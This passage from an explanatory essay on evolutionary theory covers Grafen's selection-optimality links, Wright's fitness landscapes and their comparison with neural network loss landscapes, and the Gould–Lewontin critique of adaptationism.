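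The optimization side consists of a set of phenotypes an individual could have and a quantity whose value depends on which one it has. It includes no genes and no population. A phenotype solves the problem if no other in the set gives a higher value. Economists describe a shopper choosing among affordable goods in the same way.

To join the two sides, Grafen supposes that an organism's phenotype determines how many of its eggs or sperm end up in offspring, apart from luck. He takes this number, relative to the population's average, as the quantity to maximize. He then needs two more terms. There is *scope for selection* if some possible gene would change in frequency, on average, in the next generation. There is *potential for selection* if some phenotype in the set would spread once it appeared. With these he proves four links, which the moths can illustrate:

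| If | then | With moths on sooty bark |
|---|---|---|
| every individual is optimal | there is neither scope nor potential for selection | All moths are dark, and no available color is better |
| all individuals are equally far from optimal | there is potential but no scope | All moths are light, and a dark mutant would spread |
| individuals differ in expected fitness | there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness | Half the moths are dark, and their share rises by 4.5 percentage points |
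| there is neither scope nor potential | every individual is optimal | No gene would change and no new color would spread, so every moth has the best color |

The fourth link follows from the other three. Grafen concedes that, in a world without chance, the results are not very surprising and proving them is mostly a matter of keeping track of notation.

The framework becomes more informative when chance affects reproduction. Grafen shows that the quantity to maximize is the expected value of a ratio, an organism's number of offspring divided by the population average for that year. If a population averages four offspring each in good years and one in bad years, an extra offspring counts for a quarter in a good year and for one in a bad year. A biologist who averaged the number of offspring over the years would therefore predict too little caution about bad years.

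The proofs also assume that all the genes follow the same pattern of inheritance and that all individuals face the same range of problems. Lightning may kill one animal and spare another, but each must have had the same chance of being struck. The simplest version also assumes that one organism's behavior doesn't affect another's fitness. Grafen later relaxed this assumption by replacing an organism's own offspring with inclusive fitness where relatives interact.

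Grafen thinks these results justify treating organisms as maximizing agents because the maximized quantity is the same for every trait. He writes that the organs should therefore work together "as if with a common goal". If selection on the liver favored one goal and selection on the heart another, no single agent could represent the whole animal. The shared quantity gives a mathematical basis for what Okasha calls unity of purpose. It also explains when unity fails, since the maximized quantity is different for genes with a different pattern of inheritance, such as the mitochondrial genes that stop plants from making pollen.

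### What the links leave open

In 2014 the journal *Biology and Philosophy* published a symposium on the formal Darwinism project. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen again stressed that fitness maximization in biology differs from the mathematical idea of a function that always increases as a system changes. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar raised the problem of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Mean fitness is then typically not maximized, and Sarkar finds it implausible that any closely related quantity is.

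Grafen can accept the point about mean fitness, since he never set out to defend the claim that selection maximizes it. But his proofs did assume that fitness does not depend on how common each type is in the population. Andy Gardner and John Welch had proposed treating the current mix of types as part of each individual's environment. Birch notes that the best phenotype may then change from one generation to the next, so a population may never reach it.

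Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, made the most damaging criticism. Biologists who assume that organisms maximize fitness also rely on the assumptions that the available variation includes good designs and that inheritance does not stop the best one from taking over. Neither assumption follows from the links. The links are true however small the set of phenotypes is, and even when the best genotype cannot take over, as in the sickle-cell case. They would be true even if such obstacles were everywhere and most organisms were badly designed.

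Grafen answered this in his lead article by calling cases like sickle cell exceptional and saying that some of the links hold only trivially in them, because their "if" part is false. Okasha and Paternotte reply that this happens in every case. Either all individuals are optimal, or all fall equally short of the optimum, or they differ in how close they come to it, so exactly one of the first three links applies and the other two hold trivially. They also ask how Grafen knows that the problem cases are exceptional, since genes often interact. If biologists pointed instead to the success of research that assumes maximization, that success would be the justification, and the links would add nothing to it.

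The sickle-cell equilibrium also seems to contradict the third link, because no gene is changing in frequency yet people still differ in fitness. Grafen avoids the contradiction by defining "scope for selection" over *possible* genes, including ones that nobody carries. An imaginary gene present in exactly the people who resist malaria would spread, so there is scope for selection. On this definition, any difference in fitness guarantees scope. "Neither scope nor potential" then means that everyone is equally fit and nothing available is fitter. The step from there to the conclusion that everyone is optimal is valid but very small, because the premise already contains most of what a biologist wanted to learn.

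Biologists would like to start from an ordinary stable equilibrium, where gene frequencies have stopped changing and return after a small disturbance. Birch shows that this is a different condition from having neither scope nor potential. The sickle-cell population is stable but has both. Conversely, a population in which everyone has one normal and one sickle copy has neither, because everyone is optimal, but it is not stable. Half the next generation will have two copies of the same variant, and with the fitnesses above, mean fitness will drop from 1 to about 0.76. Selection then reduces the share with the best genotype from 50 percent toward 27, taking the population further from the optimum.

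Hammerstein's streetcar model cannot be used to defend the links, because they assume no mutation, and in that model a population needs mutations to leave a temporary stop. The links also don't specify where change leads. In some lizards, three kinds of male replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Genes spread at every stage because they covary with fitness, as the third link requires, but the males never get closer to a best design.

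Grafen acknowledged much of this. Birch quotes him as admitting that such cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". In 2008 Grafen wrote that the links do not show when to expect optimal organisms, or even whether to expect them, although he thought they suggested that populations would often be close to optimal. By 2014 he was describing a "very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". The proofs do not support that stronger claim, because they would hold even if exceptions were frequent. Bourrat points out that one source of exceptions, frequency dependence, is common in nature.

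In his reply to the symposium, Grafen rejected all claims of substantive technical error but welcomed a suggestion that the links could help to define fitness. Okasha and Paternotte had pointed out that the third link alone almost determines the quantity, since any two quantities that satisfy it can differ only by a constant, such as one extra unit for every individual. The links may therefore be more useful for identifying what organisms would maximize, if they maximized anything, than for showing that they do. Gardner values Fisher's theorem for the same reason.

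### Maximizing organisms and maximizing selection

In the prisoner's dilemma, organisms look as if they maximize their own fitness, but selection does not maximize the population's fitness. A biologist who treats each organism as an agent trying to leave as many offspring as possible will correctly predict that it defects, while one who treats selection as an agent trying to raise the population's fitness will wrongly predict cooperation. Okasha and Paternotte add that in other games, a population can have the highest possible mean fitness although some of its members would do better at a different equilibrium.

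Even the claim about organisms is not true in general, as the sickle-cell case shows. But it can be true of particular traits, which is why Okasha asks for evidence from organisms. The models identify some of the conditions that limit the as-if reading, such as whether the best phenotype breeds true, whether its value depends on what others do, and whether the environment has been stable for long enough.

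Birch proposes that if selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, a trait that is close to the best available probably evolved under those conditions. A biologist who finds such a trait can therefore form hypotheses about how members of the ancestral population mated, inherited the trait and affected one another, and then look for independent evidence.

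## Fitness landscapes and neural network loss landscapes

Biologists often picture an increase in fitness as a climb. The picture comes from a diagram that the American geneticist Sewall Wright presented in 1932 at a congress in Ithaca, New York, where the organizer wanted talks that biologists without much mathematics could follow. The diagram looks like a contour map, with hills for high fitness and valleys for low, and selection moves a population uphill. Engineers similarly picture the training of a neural network as a descent on a "loss landscape". Biology had a downhill version first. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) describes a curve that the French engineer Armand Janet published in 1895, on which selection pulls species into valleys as gravity would. Fitness landscapes and loss landscapes differ in what a point is, what moves and what sets the direction, but because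 they look alike, people are tempted to apply conclusions about one to the other.

### Two maps in one diagram

Wright started from a network of gene combinations. Five genes with two forms each give 32 combinations, and each combination differs from five others in one gene and from ten others in two. Real species have far more genes. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) reports that Wright acknowledged an accurate drawing would need about 9,000 dimensions. He drew the landscape in two dimensions and did not label the axes.

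In 1986 Wright's biographer, William Provine, pointed out that Wright had interpreted the diagram in two ways. In one, each point is a genotype, and its height is the genotype's fitness. In the other, each point is a population, located by the frequencies of its gene variants, and its height is the population's mean fitness.

The sickle-cell example from the last section shows how different these maps are. The first has three points, with fitnesses of 0.85, 1 and 0.2, and its peak is the genotype with one copy of each variant. The second is a curve that runs from no sickle copies to all sickle copies. It peaks at a height of 0.874, where about 16 percent of the copies are sickle. A randomly mating population can settle at this peak, but it cannot remain made up entirely of individuals with one copy of each variant.

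Only the second map has a smooth surface, because frequencies vary continuously and genotypes do not. Provine, quoted in Khan's *Notes on Sewall Wright* (2008), thought the genotype version unintelligible and the two versions "mathematically wholly incompatible". Anyone who knows the three sickle-cell fitnesses and how people mate can calculate the whole curve, so Provine went too far in also claiming that nobody could transform one version into the other. But positions on the two maps are not interchangeable, and a reader who forgets this may think that a population "at the peak" consists of the best genotype.

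### Valleys and the shifting balance

Suppose an organism with a single copy of each gene has the variants a and b and a fitness of 1. Replacing only a with A, or only b with B, lowers its fitness to 0.9, but making both replacements raises it to 1.1. Selection usually removes each new variant before the two can combine, so the population stays at ab even though AB, two mutations away across a fitness valley, is fitter.

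Wright believed that genes interact like this so often that the landscape must have an enormous number of peaks. Selection would take a population up the nearest one and leave it there. He wrote that "the problem of evolution as I see it" was how a species could get from lower peaks to higher ones.

Wright's answer drew on cattle breeding. He had worked for the US Department of Agriculture and, Grimmer explains, thought the best results came from breeding many small herds separately and then exporting the best bulls to the rest. His "shifting balance" theory has three phases. First, in a species divided into small, partly isolated groups, chance changes in gene frequency carry some groups down into valleys. Selection then moves any group that has reached the foot of a higher peak up to the top. Finally, the groups on the highest peaks send out more migrants, which spread the better combination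 of genes through the species.

The example above shows a problem with the third phase. If a few AB organisms arrive in a population of ab and reproduce sexually, nearly all of them mate with ab, and only a quarter of the young from such a pair inherit both A and B. If each pair leaves two young, a migrant has on average half an AB offspring, and its 10 percent advantage raises that only to 0.55. The AB type would therefore almost halve in number every generation unless migrants arrived in large numbers. Many biologists also doubt that species are often divided in the way the theory needs. Pigliucci reports that the dispute was still open after more than seventy years, and that a 2007 study seemed to undermine one of the best-known examples, the blue and white flowers of a small plant in the Mojave desert.

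Pigliucci also asks why Wright considered this *the* problem of evolution. A population on a low peak has a problem only if it is supposed to reach the highest one, and nothing in the theory of selection implies that it is. If its members reproduce well enough to replace themselves, it can stay there indefinitely. Wright's question makes sense for a breeder, who wants the best cattle.

### Metaphor, heuristic or model

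Provine concluded that biologists should give up the diagram. Wright replied in 1988 that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model. The philosopher Michael Ruse developed this defense, arguing that a diagram can misrepresent the mathematics and still lead to good research, as he thought Wright's had for the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and the paleontologist G. G. Simpson. Anya Plutynski has also defended the diagram as fruitful. But Jonathan Kaplan thinks it has confused more people than it has helped, and that biologists don't need a simplified picture now that computers can handle more exact models.

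Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, side with Ruse and describe the diagram as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works sometimes, for comparing models of evolution. Wright drew six maps, each showing how a population would move under different assumptions. A large population in constant conditions stays on its peak. A very small one wanders off and eventually dies out. Only the species divided into local groups reaches a higher peak, so Wright preferred that model.

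This comparison is only as good as Wright's assumption that the fitness landscape has hills. Skipper and Dietrich acknowledge that the shape of the surface depends on what a biologist assumes about how genes interact. Wright's reply to Provine also understates how he had used the diagram. He argued from it that evolution needs chance and subdivided populations, and a mere metaphor cannot support such an inference. He was treating the landscape as an idealization, which needs stated limits.

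Pigliucci thinks the missing limits did harm, because biologists spent decades working out how populations cross valleys that may not exist. He asks them at least to say whether their landscape is one of genotypes, gene frequencies or physical traits. *Assessing the fitness landscape revolution* (2008) answers that crossing valleys is not central to every question biologists have used landscapes to study. That is true, but where it is central, the answer depends on whether a landscape with two dimensions is a fair guide to one with thousands.

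### Ridges in many dimensions

R. A. Fisher doubted this before the diagram was published. Wright had described a "very humpy" surface to him in a letter of February 1931, and Fisher replied in May that the number of stable peaks falls as the number of dimensions grows. He expected something more like a single peak with ridges along it.

Part of the reason is that a level spot is a peak only if the ground falls away in every direction. If the ground were equally likely to rise or fall along each axis, independently of the others, a quarter of level spots would be peaks on a map with two axes, but only about one in a million would be with twenty. Nearly all the others would be passes, where the ground still rises in at least one direction.

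In 1997 Sergey Gavrilets made a different argument, using mathematics that physicists developed to study how fluids seep through porous material. Suppose one in a hundred genotypes, chosen at random, is viable, with a fitness of 1, and the rest have a fitness of 0. If each genotype had four neighbors, as on a square grid, nearly all viable genotypes would be isolated. But with a thousand genes in two forms each, every genotype has a thousand neighbors, of which ten are viable on average. Nearly all viable genotypes then form one network, which a population can cross one mutation at a time without entering a valley. Gavrilets calls such a landscape "holey" because it is level ground full of holes.

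The conclusion depends on fitness being random, independent from one genotype to the next, and all or nothing. Real fitness has none of these properties. And since all genotypes on the network are equally fit, the argument shows how a population could travel far without dying, but not how it could improve. Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, therefore applied a stricter test to model landscapes of varying ruggedness, counting a path to the best genotype as accessible only if it took the fewest possible mutations and every one of them raised fitness. The probability that at least one such path exists was substantial, and it approached certainty as the number of sites grew.

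### Measured landscapes

Biologists have since measured small pieces of real landscapes. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene that together give strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. As *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* describes, they built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. Only one of the mutations increased resistance regardless of which others were present. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that selection could follow only 18 of them.

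People often cite this result as evidence that a rugged landscape tightly constrains evolution, but it also shows that selection had 18 routes to the peak. The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of mutations, exceeding three million for ten, so even if only a tiny fraction are accessible, there can be many routes. Researchers working with a related enzyme found that bacteria could reach the highest resistance only when two antibiotics were present at once, so whether a route exists also depends on the environment.

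Andrei Papkou and colleagues (2023) mapped a much larger piece of a fitness landscape. They varied nine neighboring DNA letters in the gene for an enzyme that *Escherichia coli* needs for growth. With four possible letters at each position, that makes 262,144 variants. *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* reports that they measured fitness by exposing the bacteria to the antibiotic trimethoprim and recording how common each variant was afterwards. Only 17,774 variants, or 6.8 percent, were viable, according to *How far can you go?*, a review of such studies. Papkou and colleagues counted 514 peaks, yet found many steadily rising paths to the highest ones. The review also describes another map of the same enzyme, by D'Costa and colleagues, with a single highest peak that evolution could reach from most starting points.

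Similar maps exist for the short stretches of DNA that regulatory proteins bind. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* reports 2,092 peaks among 17,765 variants, but only 58 of those peaks regulate more strongly than the natural sequence. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports 2,154 to 2,453 peaks for each of three other proteins, with 61 to 199 stronger than the natural sequence. Height on these maps is the strength of regulation, which differs from fitness, since an organism may do best with moderate regulation.

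These results don't fully support either Wright's picture or Gavrilets's. There are a great many peaks, but they often don't block the paths to high fitness. However, all the maps cover only a few positions in one gene or binding site. Biologists cannot measure a whole genome this way, so for longer distances they have to rely on predictions. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* used an AI model of proteins to estimate whether the intermediates between two related resistance enzymes, which differ at 163 positions, would work. A hundred paths that made the changes in random order led through sequences the model rated poorly, while ten paths chosen by a guided search avoided such sequences. So a ridge may well connect the two enzymes, but a population without a guide could easily miss it, and nobody has tested these intermediates in bacteria.

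### Loss landscapes

In a loss landscape, each point is one setting of all the network's parameters, and the height is the loss. Two parameters are enough to show the main features. If a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the output should equal the input, the loss is (*ab* − 1)².

At *a* = *b* = 0 the surface is level and the loss is 1. Raising both parameters together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, so this is a saddle point, like a mountain pass. The loss is zero wherever *ab* = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). The first two points lie on one continuous curve of perfect solutions. The third lies on a separate curve, and every path to it from (1, 1) crosses *a* = 0, where the loss is 1.

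Adding a second pair of parameters, *c* and *d*, makes the network multiply its input by *ab* + *cd*. The parameters can then move gradually from *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = *d* = 0 to *a* = *b* = 0.6 and *c* = *d* = 0.8, where *ab* + *cd* is still 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. They can continue to *a* = *b* = 0 and *c* = *d* = 1, after which *a* and *b* go negative while *c* and *d* shrink back to 0, until *a* = *b* = −1. The two extra dimensions provide a path around the barrier along which the loss can stay at zero.

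Large networks behave somewhat like this. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued, with reasoning close to Fisher's, that in high dimensions saddle points are a more common obstacle than the poor local minima where engineers used to worry training would get stuck. In 2018 two research groups independently found that curved paths of almost constant low loss connect networks trained separately from different starting points. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues found that a straight path of this kind connects some wide networks once the units of one have been reordered to match the other's.

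That last result also shows why connected minima in networks are weak evidence about genes. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of ten units has over three million equivalent arrangements. Engineers also usually give networks many more parameters than the task requires. Fitness landscapes may have ridges too, but biologists have to look for them, as Papkou and colleagues did. The general warning that carries over is that a process that follows local slopes may stop short of the best point, and that a two-dimensional drawing cannot show how often it will.

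The landscapes also differ in how things move across them:

| | Fitness landscape | Loss landscape |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | A cloud of differing individuals, or a point that stands for a population | Usually a single network |
| Where new variants come from | Mutation and recombination, which take no account of the slope | A calculated step down the slope |
| Size of a step | One mutation at a time, on the genotype map | A small change to many parameters at once |
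| Height | Can change with the environment and with the population itself | Fixed as long as the data and the loss function are |

The second row matters most for inference. Engineers can calculate the slope for every parameter, including in directions in which no network has moved. As in Lande's equation, a population follows a slope only in directions in which its members already differ. Inferring that a population will move somewhere because it would be better there is therefore much riskier than inferring the same about a network, even over a very short distance.

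The difference is smaller if engineers change a network by trial and error. Grimmer describes work by Whitelam and colleagues (2021) showing that randomly mutating a network's parameters, and mostly keeping the changes that help, approximates gradient descent with added noise. But their rule for keeping changes comes from physics, and Grimmer objects that it doesn't represent how populations evolve.

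A fitness landscape can change in several ways. One of Wright's six maps shows a population following a peak as the environment changes. In the prisoner's dilemma of the last section, the spread of defectors lowers everyone's fitness. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* adds that when chance affects reproduction, the landscape's shape can depend on population size, and chance can even move a population downhill in a consistent direction. A loss landscape normally stays fixed, although the random sampling in stochastic gradient descent makes the path across it noisy. When a network learns a game by playing against copies of itself, however, the loss landscape changes much as a fitness landscape does, because every improvement in the network also improves its opponent.

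Flat regions look like the closest parallel between the two kinds of landscape. If one type of organism has a fitness of 1.2 but every mutation kills its offspring, it can still lose to a type with a fitness of 1 that mutations don't harm. When a tenth of offspring carry a mutation, the first type multiplies by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, and wins. When half do, it multiplies by only 0.6 and loses to the type on the lower, flatter peak. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and researchers have observed it in populations of self-copying computer programs. Grimmer reports that Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) showed that a model from population genetics becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a certain limit, then linked survival of the flattest to flat minima in machine learning, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss.

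The parallel holds only if we specify which small changes we mean. In the two-parameter network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but adding 0.1 to *b* raises the loss to 0.01 at the first point and to 1 at the second. The loss is therefore much flatter around the first point, even though the solution is the same. For organisms, the relevant changes are the mutations that occur, at rates biologists can measure. For networks, they depend on how engineers parameterized the network and on the noise in training, so a flat minimum on a plot is not by itself evidence that a network is robust.

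## Gould and Lewontin against adaptationism

A population that climbs the nearest peak of a fitness landscape may never reach a higher one, so biologists cannot assume that the traits they find are the best possible. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the biologist Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of assuming roughly that. Both accepted that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected to a habit of research that they called the "adaptationist programme" and traced to "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent".

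The programme has two steps. First, a biologist divides an organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some function. Second, if a trait falls short, the biologist explains the shortfall as a trade-off, in which one part is worse so that the whole can be as good as possible. Suppose the dark moths are slightly paler than the bark. A biologist might answer that pigment uses energy the moths need for making eggs. This may be true, but if nobody measures how much energy the pigment uses, no evidence can count against the belief that the moths are optimal.

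"Panglossian" refers to Dr. Pangloss, a tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. He defends his own syphilis by arguing that if Columbus had not caught the disease in the West Indies, Europeans would have no chocolate.

Gould and Lewontin expected biologists to protest that they already accepted other causes of evolution, such as drift. They replied that biologists accept these causes in principle but confine them so narrowly that they never matter in practice.

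### Current use and reason for origin

In the church of San Marco in Venice, a dome rests on four round arches, which leaves a tapering spandrel at each corner. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him, where the space narrows, a man pours water from a pitcher. Any dome on four arches leaves four such spaces, and Gould and Lewontin say that the artists fitted the pictures to them. The fit is so good that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the pictures.

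Gould and Lewontin draw the same distinction between current use and reason for origin in the case of *Tyrannosaurus*. A display panel at Boston's Museum of Science called the animal's tiny front legs a puzzle and suggested that they helped it get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and a use for short legs doesn't explain why the legs shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of the changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test this by studying how the sizes of body parts vary together.

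A trait's origin and its survival can also have different explanations. If the short legs were useful, selection may have kept them from shrinking further. The legs would then have begun as a by-product and become an adaptation later.

The distinction matters in medicine too. Cancer researchers have looked for genes that protect elephants and other large animals from tumors, and have often assumed that selection favored these genes because they prevent cancer. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) point out that many such genes have other functions. BRCA2, known as a breast cancer gene, also exists in plants and fungi, where it helps with the cell division that produces reproductive cells. They propose that selection favored the general upkeep of tissues, and that low cancer rates were a by-product. If they are right, treatments that slow the aging of tissues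 may also reduce cancer.

### Is the chin a trait?

In the adaptationist programme, a biologist must first decide what counts as a trait. Gould and Lewontin's favorite example is the human chin. The upper part of the front of the jaw holds the teeth, and the lower part forms the base. The chin sticks out because the two parts grow differently, so asking what it is for may be like asking what the gap between two buildings is for.

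Biologists can now test this by using Lande's equation in reverse. In the earlier example of wings and legs, a biologist who knows how much both lengthened, and how the two traits vary together, can work out that selection favored longer wings and did not act directly on leg length.

In *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (2026), von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues did this with 46 measurements of skulls and jaws from 532 apes of 15 kinds, including humans. They estimated the same measurements for the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and found that the human skull and jaw had changed since then by more than would be expected from drift. Of the nine measurements of the chin region, three had changed as they would if selection had favored a chin directly, three showed no significant selection, and three had shrunk although selection on them alone would have enlarged them. The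 chin therefore seems to be largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes in the skull that accompanied upright walking.

The method is limited because it estimates the ancestor from living apes, without fossils. It also requires measurements that can be taken on every ape, so none of the nine measurements isolates the bony point that only humans have.

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, argued that even if selection did not favor the chin itself, it produced the chin indirectly by acting on the two growing parts of the jaw. The new results are compatible with this argument. They support the claim that selection shaped the jaw, but not that it optimized the jaw for having a chin.

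### Two nests of bluebirds

Gould and Lewontin illustrate the second step with a study of mountain bluebirds that David Barash published in 1976. While a male was away foraging, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest. He then counted how often the returning male aggressively approached the model and his own mate. Barash did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice after. In the first trial, the males were very aggressive toward the model and somewhat less so toward their mates. Over the next two trials, their aggression toward the model declined steadily, and their aggression toward their mates almost disappeared.

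Barash explained this by the risk of raising another male's young. Before the eggs are laid, a male benefits from driving off a rival and perhaps from replacing an unfaithful mate, but once they are laid, the rival can no longer father that clutch. However, the male may instead have recognized the model in the second trial as the same fake he had met before, an explanation Barash dismissed without testing.

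In this experiment, the males became more familiar with the model as nesting progressed, so the counts could not show which of the two changes affected their aggression. The obvious test is to show some males the model for the first time after the eggs are laid. Barash's explanation predicts little aggression from these males, whereas the familiarity explanation predicts as much as in the original first trial.

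Morton and colleagues repeated the study in 1978 with the closely related eastern bluebird and added a stuffed female. No male ever turned on his mate after inspecting the model. The females attacked the female model more than the males attacked the male one, and one female flew off with the female model's head. Morton and colleagues suggested that the results differed from Barash's because spare females are common in his species and scarce in theirs, so only his males could easily replace a mate they drove away. They did not conclude that Barash might be wrong. They wrote that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would" be.

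Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if it cannot fail in a careful study. The new explanation could be tested by removing females and seeing how quickly their mates replace them. It needs support from such a test because the researchers devised it to fit results they already had. Without a test, they were adjusting the supposed goal to match whatever the birds did, a kind of failure that counts against an as-if reading.

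### Five alternatives

The paper lists five alternatives to explaining a trait as an immediate adaptation:

- **Chance.** Drift can even replace a better variant with a worse one.
- **Selection on something else.** Some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi reproduce while they are still larvae. Selection favored rapid reproduction, and the larval shape of the mothers came with it, so it would be a mistake to look for a use for that shape.
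- **Selection without adaptation, or adaptation without selection.** A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread. If there is no more food than before, though, the extra young die and the species is no better suited to its surroundings. Conversely, genetically identical corals can grow into different shapes that suit different currents, without selection between them.
- **Several adequate solutions.** *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts have white, thick, squat shells. There are two ways for the shells to become white, two to become thick and three to become squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. The reason one island has a particular combination may lie only in its history.
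- **A new use for an existing part.** If blushing turns out to help people attract mates, that will not explain why blood is red.

Gould and Lewontin also recommended a tradition from continental Europe that studies an organism's whole body plan, or *Bauplan*. For example, humans are not ideally built for standing upright because so much of their body plan evolved for walking on four legs. Some members of this tradition thought that an unknown internal mechanism created new body plans, but Gould and Lewontin rejected this as close to mysticism. They held only that ancestry and development limit the changes selection can produce, often so strongly that these limits are the most interesting part of the explanation.

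### Should biologists look for adaptations first?

Mayr agreed that many adaptive explanations lacked support, but thought biologists should still try them first. He argued that nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance, whereas a biologist can show that selection probably produced it by showing that selection would favor it. He thought biologists should attribute a trait to chance only tentatively, and only after every adaptive explanation has failed. He also defended trying a second adaptive explanation when the first fails. Nobody considers it bad science that researchers studying how birds find their way have investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn.

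His best argument is that this approach has led to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host have often evolved similar bristles, which suit the host's hair. The match is so close that an expert can look at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host. Such comparisons are better evidence of adaptation than a plausible story about one species.

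The comparison with bird navigation is weaker. Everyone already knew that birds find their way, so something had to guide them, but a biologist who begins to study a trait may not know whether it has a function. The philosopher Ron Amundson notes that Gould and Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists replace each refuted adaptive explanation with another, and so never give up the belief that the trait is an adaptation of some kind. They never called the particular explanations unfalsifiable.

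Mayr's rule also tends to blur the distinction between a trait's current use and its origin, because showing that selection would favor a trait now does not show that selection produced it. And biologists can test for chance more easily than he thought. The study of the chin, for example, started by calculating how much skulls would change by drift alone. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) argues that it is important to start from a neutral hypothesis like this.

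### Were the spandrels necessary?

Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, attacked the architectural example itself. Strictly, a spandrel is what remains of a wall after someone cuts an arch through it, and the curved triangles under the dome of San Marco are *pendentives*. The builders could instead have supported the dome on squinches, small arches built across the corners, a method Byzantine architects had known since about the seventh century. Something had to go in the corners, which Dennett calls an "obligatory design opportunity", but the builders chose what. He thinks they chose pendentives because a smooth surface is ideal for mosaics, and displaying mosaics was the main purpose of the church. If so, Gould and Lewontin's example of a by-product is actually an adaptation.

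Gould, in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that only the number of pendentives and their roughly triangular shape were supposed to be inevitable. He is right at least about the number, since a builder who uses squinches also has four corners to fill, but the smooth curve was a choice. The original argument would have been safer with spandrels in the strict sense, which Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*, considers uncontroversially to be leftover pieces with no important structural purpose.

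So whether a pendentive is a by-product depends on which of its features one asks about, much as with the chin. Olson (2019), in *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, credits the 1979 paper with a major advance because it prompted biologists to study how development limits the variation available to selection. But he rejects the existence of "architectural constraint", where a trait follows inevitably from how an organism is built.

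The category does look doubtful. The four corners are inevitable only because they are part of a dome on four arches, so they are hardly a separate trait. The chin is a by-product in a looser sense, because its measurements vary together with others that selection favored. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* uses "spandrel" in this sense too, for a model in which large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for more ovarian follicles. Links like these are not strictly inevitable, and Mayr notes that selection can change how body parts scale with one another. Biologists therefore have to measure how strong a link is before they can say it prevented selection from improving a trait.

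### Stories and hypotheses

David Queller, who defended agential thinking with his example of siblings, thought the paper owed its influence to its style. *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller 1995) parodies Gould and Lewontin's wordplay and literary allusions to show how colorful language can mislead. Queller argues that "stories" is a loaded word for hypotheses. Biologists proposed many hypotheses in the 1970s because they had new tools for explaining social behavior, and testing took longer. He admits that some biologists claimed more than their evidence supported.

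He also claims that Pangloss belongs with the critics of adaptationism, because Pangloss explains syphilis as a consequence of something else, as in the second of the five alternatives. But Pangloss also insists that the whole arrangement is the best possible, and a biologist can call a trait a by-product without believing that.

Queller reports that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin's critique mention its alternatives, explain why they don't work in the case at hand, and settle on adaptation. He takes this as a sign that the alternatives have led to few discoveries. It also suggests that the critique succeeded, since Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider other explanations before choosing an adaptive one.

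Gould and Lewontin argue against concluding that selection optimized a trait for X merely because the trait does X or because a story about X is plausible. Their argument allows that conclusion when there is good evidence for it, but doesn't settle whether it would then be literally true or a useful idealization.

Even a biologist who reasons like a designer has to allow for by-products. Dennett imagines a perfectly designed factory with an excellent system for collecting wastepaper. Nobody could explain why the system is so good without first recognizing that the wastepaper has no purpose.

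## Kinds of adaptationism and attempts to test them

People who call themselves adaptationists can disagree about how much of evolution selection explains. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views and points out that evidence against one need not count against the others:

- **Empirical adaptationism** is the claim that selection is powerful and acts everywhere, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that biologists can therefore largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone.
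- **Explanatory adaptationism** is the claim that the apparent design of organisms, and their fit to their surroundings, are the big questions in biology, and that selection is the big answer.
- **Methodological adaptationism** is a piece of advice, that the best way to study organisms is to look for adaptation and good design.

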